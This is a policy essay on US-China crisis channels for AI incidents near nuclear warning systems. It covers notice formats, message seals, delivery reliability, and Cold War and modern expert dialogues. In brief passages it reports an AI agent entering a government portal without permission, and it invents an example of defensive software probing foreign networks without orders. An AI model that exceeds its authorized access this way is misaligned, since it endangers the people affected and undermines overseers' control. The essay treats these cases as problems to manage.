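Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" (SI). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only the phrase "AI-related incidents". AI researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than any person. An American engineer on duty might therefore dismiss a Chinese notice about a faulty image-recognition program because the program is not superintelligent. One line in the operating instructions defining SI as any AI system would prevent this.

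Neither text defines an incident or lists what a notice should contain. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident meant "a stolen model", a computer intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". On the Saturday after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. A useful notice would not have to reveal much, since a government can report what a model did without explaining how the company trained it.

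In a speech in New York in November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the line so far. According to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, it was still under construction and would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own superintelligence models. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

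The phrase "its own models" leaves some cases unclear. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American power grid, and China could fairly deny that the incident was its own. The phrase also seems to leave out the case that matters most for nuclear warning, in which an old, ordinary program mistakes something harmless for an attack.

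Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account promised an action plan for the wider relationship and more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no further details. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which decisions this covers or how anyone would check.

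By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open, who would answer it or what would count as an incident. The two presidents are due to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What should trigger a notice

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers human life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. The definition would cover a runaway system or an attack on several countries' infrastructure, but it excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

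The definition would probably exclude a recent case that people cite as a reason for having the line. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal without permission. Nobody's life was in danger, and no large-scale response was necessary. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how one could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A similar intrusion into a Chinese military network might also do no harm but look like the start of a war.

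In a nuclear crisis, a better trigger for a notice would be any behavior by a country's AI system that the other side could reasonably take for an attack. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* offers categories that could help staff apply this rule. She separates technical failures from government decisions, and divides the decisions into intentional disruption or destruction and accidental or unauthorized acts. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, suggests that the two countries define these terms together. He also suggests that they give advance notice of military exercises involving AI, such as drone swarms, and report the safety lessons afterward.

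A broad trigger could produce so many notices that the staff stop reading them. The 1988 agreement avoids this by covering only large missiles, which countries launch rarely. AI systems misbehave every day, so the channel would need two grades of message. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers that govern when and how staff use the channel, and they want it to handle routine exchanges as well as emergencies.

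### Who should run it

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because governments are especially quick to cut off military contacts during political disputes. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models for the government and knows the companies that make them. The Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator, would run the Chinese side.

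The weakness of this arrangement is that notices have gotten stuck in foreign ministries before, as in 1962 and 1995. A Chinese notice about a program probing American warning satellites would have to get from the State Department to Strategic Command. One remedy is to have a military deputy, as the American risk reduction center does. Having a warning officer on each shift would be better still.

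Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang and Melanie Sisson, both members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, published their proposals in September in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang fears that if one country's defensive software responded to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

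Sisson and Jiang pair the line with restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Such restrictions would make notices more useful, because if both sides have promised that no AI may attack NC3 by itself, an intrusion is either a malfunction worth reporting or a broken promise. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

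A military AI line would also have to work alongside the Treasury's channel and the Pentagon's working group. Without a rule for choosing, an officer with only ten minutes to act might call the wrong one. The simplest rule would be to send every urgent notice over all of them with the same reference number, so that receivers know the copies concern one event.

The two sides also need staff with matching expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that Washington sent technical experts to the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Staff who know how a model fails will learn little from counterparts who can only repeat policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize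 action, the leaders will have produced "a channel rather than a process".

### What a notice should contain

A standard form lets each side settle the translation in peacetime, when they have time to argue about it. Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from existing ways of classifying AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entries below are invented for a case in which defensive software has exceeded its authorized limits.

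| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Notice 14, 03:20 Universal Time |
| What happened | A program that protects our military network began probing foreign networks without orders |
| What you may see | Repeated login attempts at your satellite ground stations, from the listed addresses |
| What we have done | Disconnected the program at 03:12; all attempts should stop by 03:30 |
| What we do not know | Whether it entered any of your systems |
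| What we ask of you | Confirm that a person has read this; no other reply is necessary |
| Next message | 04:00, even if we have learned nothing more |

The Russian radar crews needed the information in the third field in 1995. The fifth field makes the message more believable, because an honest sender rarely knows everything ten minutes after an accident. If the sender hasn't promised a next message, the receiver has to guess what a long silence means.

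Each side should write in its own language, as on the 1963 hotline, and attach the standard form in both languages. If the sender translates the message, any mistake becomes part of the official text. AI translation would save minutes, but staff should keep the original beside it so they can check the wording, as Thompson wanted to do with Kosygin's Russian.

### Proving who sent a message

Software can now imitate a familiar voice on the telephone, so an officer cannot rely on recognizing the caller. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl recommends that the two governments promise not to use AI to fake or manipulate each other's official messages, and that they agree on ways to verify text and voice. The promise would not bind a third country or a criminal trying to provoke a dispute.

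A forger could alter a genuine message as well as invent one. The original hotline encrypted its text with a one-time tape, a random key that both ends held and used only once. Without the tape, an attacker could not read the message but could guess part of its wording and change those letters in transit. If the guess was right, the receiver would decode a false text.

A mathematical seal lets the receiver detect whether a message has been altered. Suppose that a short message is a number *m*, and that the two ends share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, used only for this message. The sender calculates *a* × *m* + *b*, divides by a large prime number *p*, and sends the remainder as the seal. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the seal does not match. Someone who changes *m* without knowing *a* has to guess the new seal, with a one in *p* chance of being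 right. If *p* has nineteen digits, that chance is less than one in a billion billion.

This seal does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, unlike the encryption methods in which AI companies found flaws in the autumn of 2026. Couriers have to keep bringing both ends fresh secret numbers, but this is easy for a line between two capitals. The seal proves who sent the message, but the sender may still be lying or mistaken.

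### From the first desk to the warning crew

Suppose a notice reaches the night desk of a foreign ministry. It then goes to the arms control department, the defense ministry and finally the radar center, where a fourth desk has to tell the crew. If each desk passes the notice on in time 95 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the crew has about an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴) of receiving it in time. Nearly one notice in five would not reach the crew in time, even though every desk has a good record.

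A second, independent route with four desks fails just as often. But both routes fail together only about 3 percent of the time (0.19 × 0.19), so at least one copy arrives about 97 percent of the time. In general, if each desk succeeds with probability *q* and there are *k* independent routes of *n* desks each, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 1 − (1 − *qⁿ*)*ᵏ*.

| Arrangement | Chance that the crew gets the notice |
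|---|---|
| One route, four desks at 95% | 81% |
| One route, two desks at 95% | 90% |
| One route, four desks at 99% | 96% |
| Two independent routes, four desks each at 95% | 97% |
| Two routes that share the last desk, all at 95% | 93% |

Adding a route helps about as much as making every desk on the first route nearly perfect, and it is probably easier. Cutting out desks also helps. But the last row is more realistic, because two routes into the same radar center often end with the same officer. Routes can also fail together for other reasons, such as a national holiday or an order from above to ignore the Americans. The percentages are invented, and the real ones may be much worse for a notice that looks unimportant.

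Speed can matter more than reliability. A notice that passes through four desks in turn, with ten minutes at each, would arrive after forty minutes, which is longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. An urgent notice should therefore go to the warning center and the ministry at the same time, and the ministry can add its comments afterwards.

Regular tests show whether a route performs acceptably. The hourly tests of the 1963 hotline show that the machines at both ends work, but not that a message would reach a radar crew. A full test would send a harmless notice without warning, record when the crew received it, and ask them what they would then expect to see. A route that delivers 95 percent of its notices has only about a 5 percent chance of delivering 59 in a row, so such a run would be fair evidence that a route delivers more than 95 percent. At one test a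 week, 59 tests would take a little over a year.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" and that tests are an easy way to start one. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest standing talks modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. The two sides would agree on definitions and notice procedures and review each incident afterwards. Based on the maritime talks, Godek and Elmgren think such contacts last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical benefit.

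### A shared network for nuclear states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so linking every pair directly would take 36 separate lines. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a single system for all of them, called CATALINK. Each government would use a device, nicknamed the Brick, that does little besides send and receive short messages, which gives an intruder fewer ways in. A network would relay each message over many paths and radio frequencies, so that it could still arrive if the internet or the power grid failed. The designs would be open to inspection, because no government would trust its rival's secret equipment.

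CATALINK would help most in a war that had already damaged ordinary communications, or between countries such as India and China that need a hotline but distrust each other's technology. No nuclear state is known to have adopted it. It would have made little difference in 1995 or 2022, when people rather than equipment failed.

### When the other side does not answer

The strongest objection to all these channels is that a government may leave a line unanswered to punish a rival or keep it nervous. Some Chinese officers have compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a reckless driver, meaning that the Americans would patrol closer to China if they knew a phone call could calm things down afterwards.

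Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University gave a second reason in War on the Rocks in January 2026. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A Chinese officer who doesn't answer may therefore just lack permission to speak, but an American caller could easily misread the silence as hostility.

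Good design can help with the second reason. Most notices only need to be read, so the receiving officer should have standing permission to confirm receipt without commenting on policy. The Oreshnik warning needed no conversation, and the Kremlin said it went out automatically. The sending officer should also have advance permission to send notices, which the Indian officers probably lacked in 2022.

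Deliberate silence is harder to prevent. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same dangers, since neither would then gain by suspending the channel for leverage. They see signs of this in Xi's recent warnings about "technological loss of control" and in the Trump administration's closer oversight of new models. Fear of runaway AI or terrorists could keep the channel open for those subjects. It would help less in a clash over Taiwan, where each side might want the other to worry about what its machines would do next.

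A government could also misuse the channel by sending false notices. For example, it could order a cyberattack and then report that an AI system had done it by accident. Such a notice is much harder to check than the notice of a rocket launch. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, therefore wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling genuine failures from hostile acts. The invented notice above includes a simple one, a prediction that the login attempts will stop by 03:30, which the receiver can check. A government that was lying could also meet that deadline, but it would have to end its attack to do so.

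## Standing expert groups and people trained in more than one field

A notice is easier to believe when the officer receiving it has met the senders and knows how they think. Governments seldom give their officers that experience, so most of the people who have it are scientists and former officials who meet counterparts from rival countries year after year. Some of their groups have changed a government's views, while others have written reports that officials ignored.

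| Group | Who sits in it | How often it meets | Route to officials | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Conferences, from 1957 | Senior scientists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries | Once or twice a year in the 1960s | Members' own contacts | Gave rivals their first regular contact |
| Soviet-American Disarmament Study, 1964–75 | A small group of American and Soviet scientists | Eight joint sessions in twelve years | Briefings in Washington; Soviet members' access to leaders | Probably helped turn Moscow against missile defenses |
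| Seismic monitoring project, from 1986 | American seismologists and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Worked together in the field | An Academy vice president | Showed that foreigners could monitor a Soviet test site from nearby |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Mostly senior AI scientists, Chinese and Western | Four times by July 2025 | Public statements | Unclear |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | More than 100 AI experts | About one main report a year | Governments commission it | Gave rivals a text that both can cite |
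| UN debates on military AI | Diplomats from nearly all governments | Every year | Members are officials | Produced resolutions that some nuclear states opposed |

### The scientists who argued against missile defense

Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first Pugwash conference in 1957. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons together, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's study of what the conferences achieved.

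Their best-known cause was limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists thought these defenses made nuclear war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and enough interceptors to stop 200. If one side strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's missiles, the other has only 150 left to fire back, and the interceptors can stop them all. A leader who thinks war is coming then has a reason to strike first. Without interceptors, the 150 missiles would land, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation. Defenses also give each side a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's interceptors.

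Many Soviet scientists found it strange to think that both countries were safer if both stayed vulnerable. The historian Matthew Evangelista writes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the Soviet members of Pugwash did not at first accept this idea, and that Soviet generals still planned to strike first if they saw an American attack coming. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year, and two Americans who knew him credited the informal meetings in between.

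The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that the American scientists in those 1964 conversations proposed a treaty to limit ABMs. They argued that the defenses would fail against a determined enemy and would speed up the arms race.

Much of the persuading happened outside the main conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, explains that scientists who wanted to influence policy needed a smaller and more effective forum than Pugwash. They set up the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led for most of its existence. Its first joint session, held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, lasted two weeks. The Ford Foundation paid for the American side. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' catalog of the group's papers, *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, shows that Doty's committee also met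 alone about once a month that year to prepare.

American officials had less success with the same argument. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin why missile defenses were dangerous, but Kosygin rejected the idea. That December the scientists met in Moscow for three days. The American group included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later. The Soviet group included Aleksandr Shchukin, who later helped negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

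The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

Several scholars think the scientists mattered a great deal. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to a group of American experts whose ideas were taken up first by their own government and then by the Soviet Union. Kubbig credits the two groups with a "radical change" in Moscow's position on ABMs. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), uses Russian archives to argue that networks of scientists influenced Soviet arms control policy.

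Rani examined each claim in this argument and found strong evidence that Americans changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, and weak evidence that those scientists then changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Soviet members of Pugwash knew powerful people, but almost no record survives of what the members told them.

Another explanation is that Soviet leaders had lost faith in their own ABM program. They wanted an arms control success, and they would have lost little by giving up a weapon that did not work. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders were still hopeful about ABMs and needed the scientists to persuade them. So there is a roughly even chance that the scientists made the difference, which is still impressive for a few dozen people on a foundation grant.

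The American government also had its own reasons for signing the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's senior officials valued it because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat. Rani doubts that it slowed the arms race much, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing. Rani thinks its main benefits were that it made later talks easier and showed each government that the other described nuclear strategy in similar terms.

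A doctoral student of arms control history raised another problem in a comment on Rani's study, which is that studying the most famous success teaches little about how expert groups usually do. Rani agreed and said the case was meant to show the most a dialogue can achieve.

Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* concludes that the West influenced the East more than the East influenced the West at the Pugwash meetings. This may be hard to repeat with China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Americans who set out to teach a finished theory of AI risk could therefore fail, even if the theory is right.

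### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists can also collect facts together, which leaves less to argue about. In the mid-1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. American analysts were estimating the size of each explosion from seismic waves recorded far away. The hot rock under Nevada, where the United States tested its own weapons, absorbs more of these waves than the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

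Suppose the difference in rock adds 0.35 to the magnitude. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410. Government analysts did correct for the difference, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. An honest error in the correction could therefore make a legal test look like Soviet cheating.

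In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each other's nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Soviet site. Their main partner was Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, several of the Americans worked through Velikhov's committee of Soviet scientists.

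The recordings showed how well the Kazakh rock carried seismic waves, and the project weakened the American argument that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its soil. But the Soviet Union was not testing when the Americans arrived, and after it resumed in February 1987, its military made them switch off their instruments during explosions. Official teams measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and in 1990 the governments agreed on new rules for verifying the 1974 limit. The scientists had an unusually willing partner in Gorbachev, who already wanted to end testing.

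In a similar project for AI, engineers from two countries could run the same tests on the same published model and compare the results to see whether they measure failure differently. They would need no secret software. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and exercises that both countries run jointly or in parallel.

### AI scientists' dialogues and a report for governments

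The nearest modern counterpart to early Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior AI scientists from China and the West. Its leading members include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist at Tsinghua. The group has met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, its members agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

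The dialogues' statements already show more agreement than Pugwash had after its first few years. But the members are mainly AI researchers, so the dialogues do little to correct an engineer's mistaken idea of how a warning center works. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments can tell how much the statements have influenced policy. Experts from both countries still talk about agreeing on red lines as something for the future.

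The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a more direct route to officials because governments asked for it after a 2023 summit in Britain. The second full edition came out on February 3, 2026, and drew on more than 100 experts from 30 countries, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). The experts summarize the evidence and leave policy to governments.

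Some evidence suggests that the report is used across national borders. Just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it to argue that AI was advancing fast and that its risks were a global problem. Because China took part in the report, a Chinese analyst can quote it without seeming to repeat an American claim. However, the report covers general-purpose models, so planners will find little in it about specialized warning software.

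### Votes at the United Nations

In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution about the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear states to keep humans in control of these systems and to say so in published policies. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

Governments with nuclear weapons tend to resist instructions about their forces from a body in which most members have no such weapons and many want to abolish them. None of the nuclear-armed governments attended the 2017 UN conference that wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Publishing a policy on AI would also raise questions about which systems it covers, which their military staffs would rather not answer.

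Three months after the United States voted against the resolution, a defense official denied any plan to abandon the principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed. A diplomat who saw only the vote might conclude that Washington had abandoned it. The Russian vote is harder to interpret, because Russia had made no such pledge by early 2025. Anyone who reports votes like these to their capital should include the governments' explanations along with the count.

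UN votes are useful mainly for countries that are not part of the Chinese-American talks. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects geopolitical difficulties for any resolution and suggests a quicker way to reach the smaller nuclear states. China could talk to Pakistan and the United States to India, and both could offer training and technical help. Jiang thinks such countries may face a greater risk of losing control in a crisis because they are developing military AI outside the main nuclear treaty.

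### Who sat across the table in Geneva

The official US-China talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, are the usual example of mismatched delegations. Two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

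The mismatch was real but smaller than people often say, because China's delegation also included officials from its science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration. The difference was that a department responsible for the whole relationship with the United States led China's delegation, and such a department has to treat AI as one dispute among many. In Geneva the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. An engineer who wanted to discuss how a model fails would have needed a counterpart with permission to discuss it.

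The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. The choice of delegates cannot be blamed for all of that delay, since an American election and a worsening dispute over chips also intervened. The newsletter that reported Cai's views credits the Geneva talks with the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made six months later, but this is at most partly true, because American officials had begun work on the statement before the talks.

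As a simple precaution, the two sides can exchange lists of names and job descriptions a month before they meet, with a sentence on what each person may discuss. If one side plans to send a model tester and the other has no counterpart, there is still time to add one. The 2026 dialogue, which the Treasury leads for the United States, needs this as much as the Geneva talks did, because finance officials know little about missile warning.

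### People who cross fields

A person who understands two of the three communities can catch a misreading before it reaches a meeting. Few programs train such people, and most of those programs start with nuclear specialists.

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator is the closest fit. It began in March 2026 and was due to end in December. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave it $400,000, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). Members keep their jobs while they spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area with people who build AI, attend monthly online seminars and work in small groups on practical problems such as early warning and crisis communications. Most have at least seven to ten years' experience.

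The accelerator's first class had 26 members from more than 100 applicants, at a cost of roughly $15,000 each. Four worked for the Joint Staff at the Pentagon, and others came from the nuclear weapons laboratories, NATO and the UN's disarmament office, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). One worked at the State Department center that exchanges missile notices with Russia. If the center ever receives a notice about a misbehaving AI program, it would help to have someone on staff who understands why it matters.

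None of the 26 worked for an AI company, and none worked for a Chinese or Russian institution. In the first year, the organizers favored applicants from the United States, its allies and its partners, though they hope to widen this later. The program should therefore reduce misreadings between American nuclear staff and American engineers, but it will do less to reduce those between Washington and Beijing.

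| Program | People trained | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Carnegie Accelerator | 26 in 2026 | Nuclear practitioners learn about AI |
| Public Policy and Nuclear Threats boot camp | 32 in 2026 | Younger specialists learn nuclear policy |
| American Nuclear Society fellowship | 2 a year | Nuclear specialists work in Congress |

The boot camp, at the University of California San Diego, lasts almost two weeks and chose its 32 members from nearly 150 applicants, according to its host, IGCC (2026). It has run since 2003 and has trained some 700 people if earlier classes were about as large. The fellowship places nuclear specialists in a group of about 30 scientists who work in Congress, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Congressional Fellowship program seeks 2027 applicants* (2026). The three programs train about 60 people a year in total, and only the 26 in the first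 program are there specifically to study AI and nuclear weapons together.

Other fellowships mix fields more or less by accident. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a Marine Corps pilot and a computer scientist who has studied the inner workings of language models, and CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2025* includes a doctoral student in robotics and AI at MIT. These fellows probably taught the others something, but nobody planned the curriculum around that exchange.

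The largest gap is training for AI engineers in how nuclear warning works. Much of the material is secret, but in a day an engineer could learn the public steps from a sensor reading to a president's briefing, and practice writing a one-sentence warning about a model's limits that a duty officer could use. A precedent for this is the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts, which Italian members of Pugwash founded in 1966. Evangelista notes that they regard it as Pugwash's teaching arm, and that it has run courses for more than fifty years, including many seminars in China.

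Short courses could lead officers to rely too much on AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI did this, and five days of demonstrations by the people who build the models could leave an officer with only that much knowledge. The monthly seminars may correct this, and a session in which the class watches the tools fail would too. The Accelerator's announcement lists criteria for choosing members but no test of what they have learned by the end.

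### Experts who speak for their governments

Members of a Track 2 dialogue are supposed to speak for themselves, but Cold War governments worked hard to prevent them from doing so. The Soviet government decided which scientists could attend Pugwash and watched what they said there. China used its delegation to pursue state interests. The US State Department once barred some American scientists who advised the government from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues.

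American members also took instructions, at least informally. On December 5, 1967, three weeks before the Moscow meeting, Doty's group met officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the arms control agency. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), the officials listed the Soviet weapons they were curious about and suggested what to say if the Soviets brought up American plans to put several warheads on one missile. Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised the scientists to stop using the word "freeze", which had picked up "a somewhat bad implication". The CIA, meanwhile, was reporting on the invitation in a document now titled *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967).

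The talks still had some value. Rani found that whatever influence the scientists had came through their connections to people in power, and a Soviet physicist whom the leadership ignored could not have passed anything on. The Soviet government's monitoring of its own delegation may even have helped, because officials who read the reports encountered the American argument against ABMs. Political leaders took notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military man disagreed about ABMs at a 1967 conference.

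An expert group has to balance its independence against its access to officials. When the scientists offered to carry some American seismic data to Moscow, Kohler sensibly refused, saying it should go first through official channels. He also preferred that they have no formal link with the embassy. Officials could tell the scientists what the government wanted to learn, but did not use them as messengers. A Soviet listener could still assume that every American question came from the Pentagon. Members can reduce this suspicion by telling the other side at the start whom they have briefed and whom they will brief afterwards.

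### Reports that go nowhere

In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report on cyberattacks and nuclear command systems. Chinese and American experts had agreed that spying on a network that also carries nuclear orders could look like the start of an attack on nuclear forces. Jiang writes that the points raised in this dialogue "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

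Jiang's account suggests why. Trust over cybersecurity was very low, and each government kept accusing the other of hacking. The United States had also spent years developing ways to disable an enemy's missiles before launch, partly through cyberattacks on the systems that control them. Promising to stay out of Chinese command networks would have meant giving up part of that work. The 2021 report proposed that both governments give up something they wanted, whereas Soviet leaders in 1972 may have given up a weapon they no longer believed in.

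Better distribution would not have solved this, but a report can still be useful later, when the timing is better. Kubbig lists timing among the conditions for Pugwash's success. Jiang now proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI systems inside nuclear command, including by poisoning their data. This is narrower than a promise about all networks and may be easier to accept.

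Declarations written for no particular reader do worse. At a conference in Chicago in July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts called on every nuclear state to require at least two people to approve any use of nuclear weapons. Angry Planet called this a good policy but questioned whether anyone in power was listening. In the United States, the rule would end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so a declaration would need to reach the members of Congress who could change the law.

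### When nuclear ideas fit AI badly

Some of the ideas that nuclear experts bring to AI discussions do not apply to AI. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) gives the main reasons: states do not control AI the way they control warheads, nobody has reliable tools to verify an AI agreement, and AI is harder to contain. Jones still wants nuclear experts involved because they know how to build rules between rivals. The commentary also suggests inviting people from AI companies to nuclear policy workshops.

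A familiar term can make a weak comparison look strong. Some AI experts have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run that might bring dominance looks much like any other. A state therefore could not easily tell when its threat applied, and its rival might not know that its own training run had triggered the threat. A nuclear strategist and an AI engineer working together should find this problem quickly, though either could miss it alone.

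The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 people, suggests two useful questions to ask of any proposal in such discussions: which historical comparisons it relies on and what evidence would count against it. It also recommends that agencies build "translation infrastructure", meaning technical staff and trusted contacts with AI developers, so that officials can check claims about AI without depending on the companies' assurances.

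### Choices for a convener

The first decision in starting a group is how many people to invite. Every member can spend an hour alone with each member of the other side in six hours if each country sends six people, but this would take fifty hours if each sent fifty, which is more than any conference allows. A large meeting is a good place to find the right people, as Pugwash was for Doty's group, but a group of about a dozen is better for persuasion.

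Each side should include someone who has worked in a warning center, someone who tests AI models and someone who has negotiated with the other country. Retired officers are the obvious choice for the warning-center seat, since serving ones can rarely speak freely. Their knowledge goes out of date, so a member who retired ten years ago should be replaced. A convener should also choose deputies, since losing a member can delay the group's work. When Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet side of the disarmament study, died in 1973, that year's meeting was postponed to the following February.

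Eight years passed between the group's first session and the ABM Treaty. A three-year grant would have run out in 1967, and that summer Kosygin was still arguing for missile defenses. It makes sense to promise members at least five years and, because AI changes too fast for an eight-year agenda, to let them rewrite the agenda every year. A third of the seats could change every two years to bring in people who know current models without breaking up the members' friendships.

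Money from either government, or from a company whose product is under discussion, gives the other side an easy reason to dismiss the results. Foundations paid for the Soviet-American study and now pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but they have views too. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the Federation's workshops, campaigns for stricter control of AI. A convener can limit the problem by having more than one funder, publishing their names and keeping them out of the choice of members. It is also wise to raise the final year's money first. The Soviet-American study ended in 1975 when its Ford grant expired, after its members had spent more than a decade learning to talk to one another.

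Expert groups need to take the most care over how their findings reach officials, and many leave this until the report is finished. Before the first meeting, a convener can ask a named official in each capital what question they would like answered, and arrange to brief them within two weeks of every session. The official should have a technical adviser present, since findings about how software fails are easily lost when retold. If no official in either capital will take the briefing, the group can still train its members, but it should not expect to change policy. Members also need to agree in advance which points they may pass on and whether to name the person who made them. The group should keep a list of what it recommended, whom it told and what they replied. Historians have had to guess at this for Pugwash because so few of the Soviet conversations left a record.

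## Exercises and tests that show whether misreadings remain

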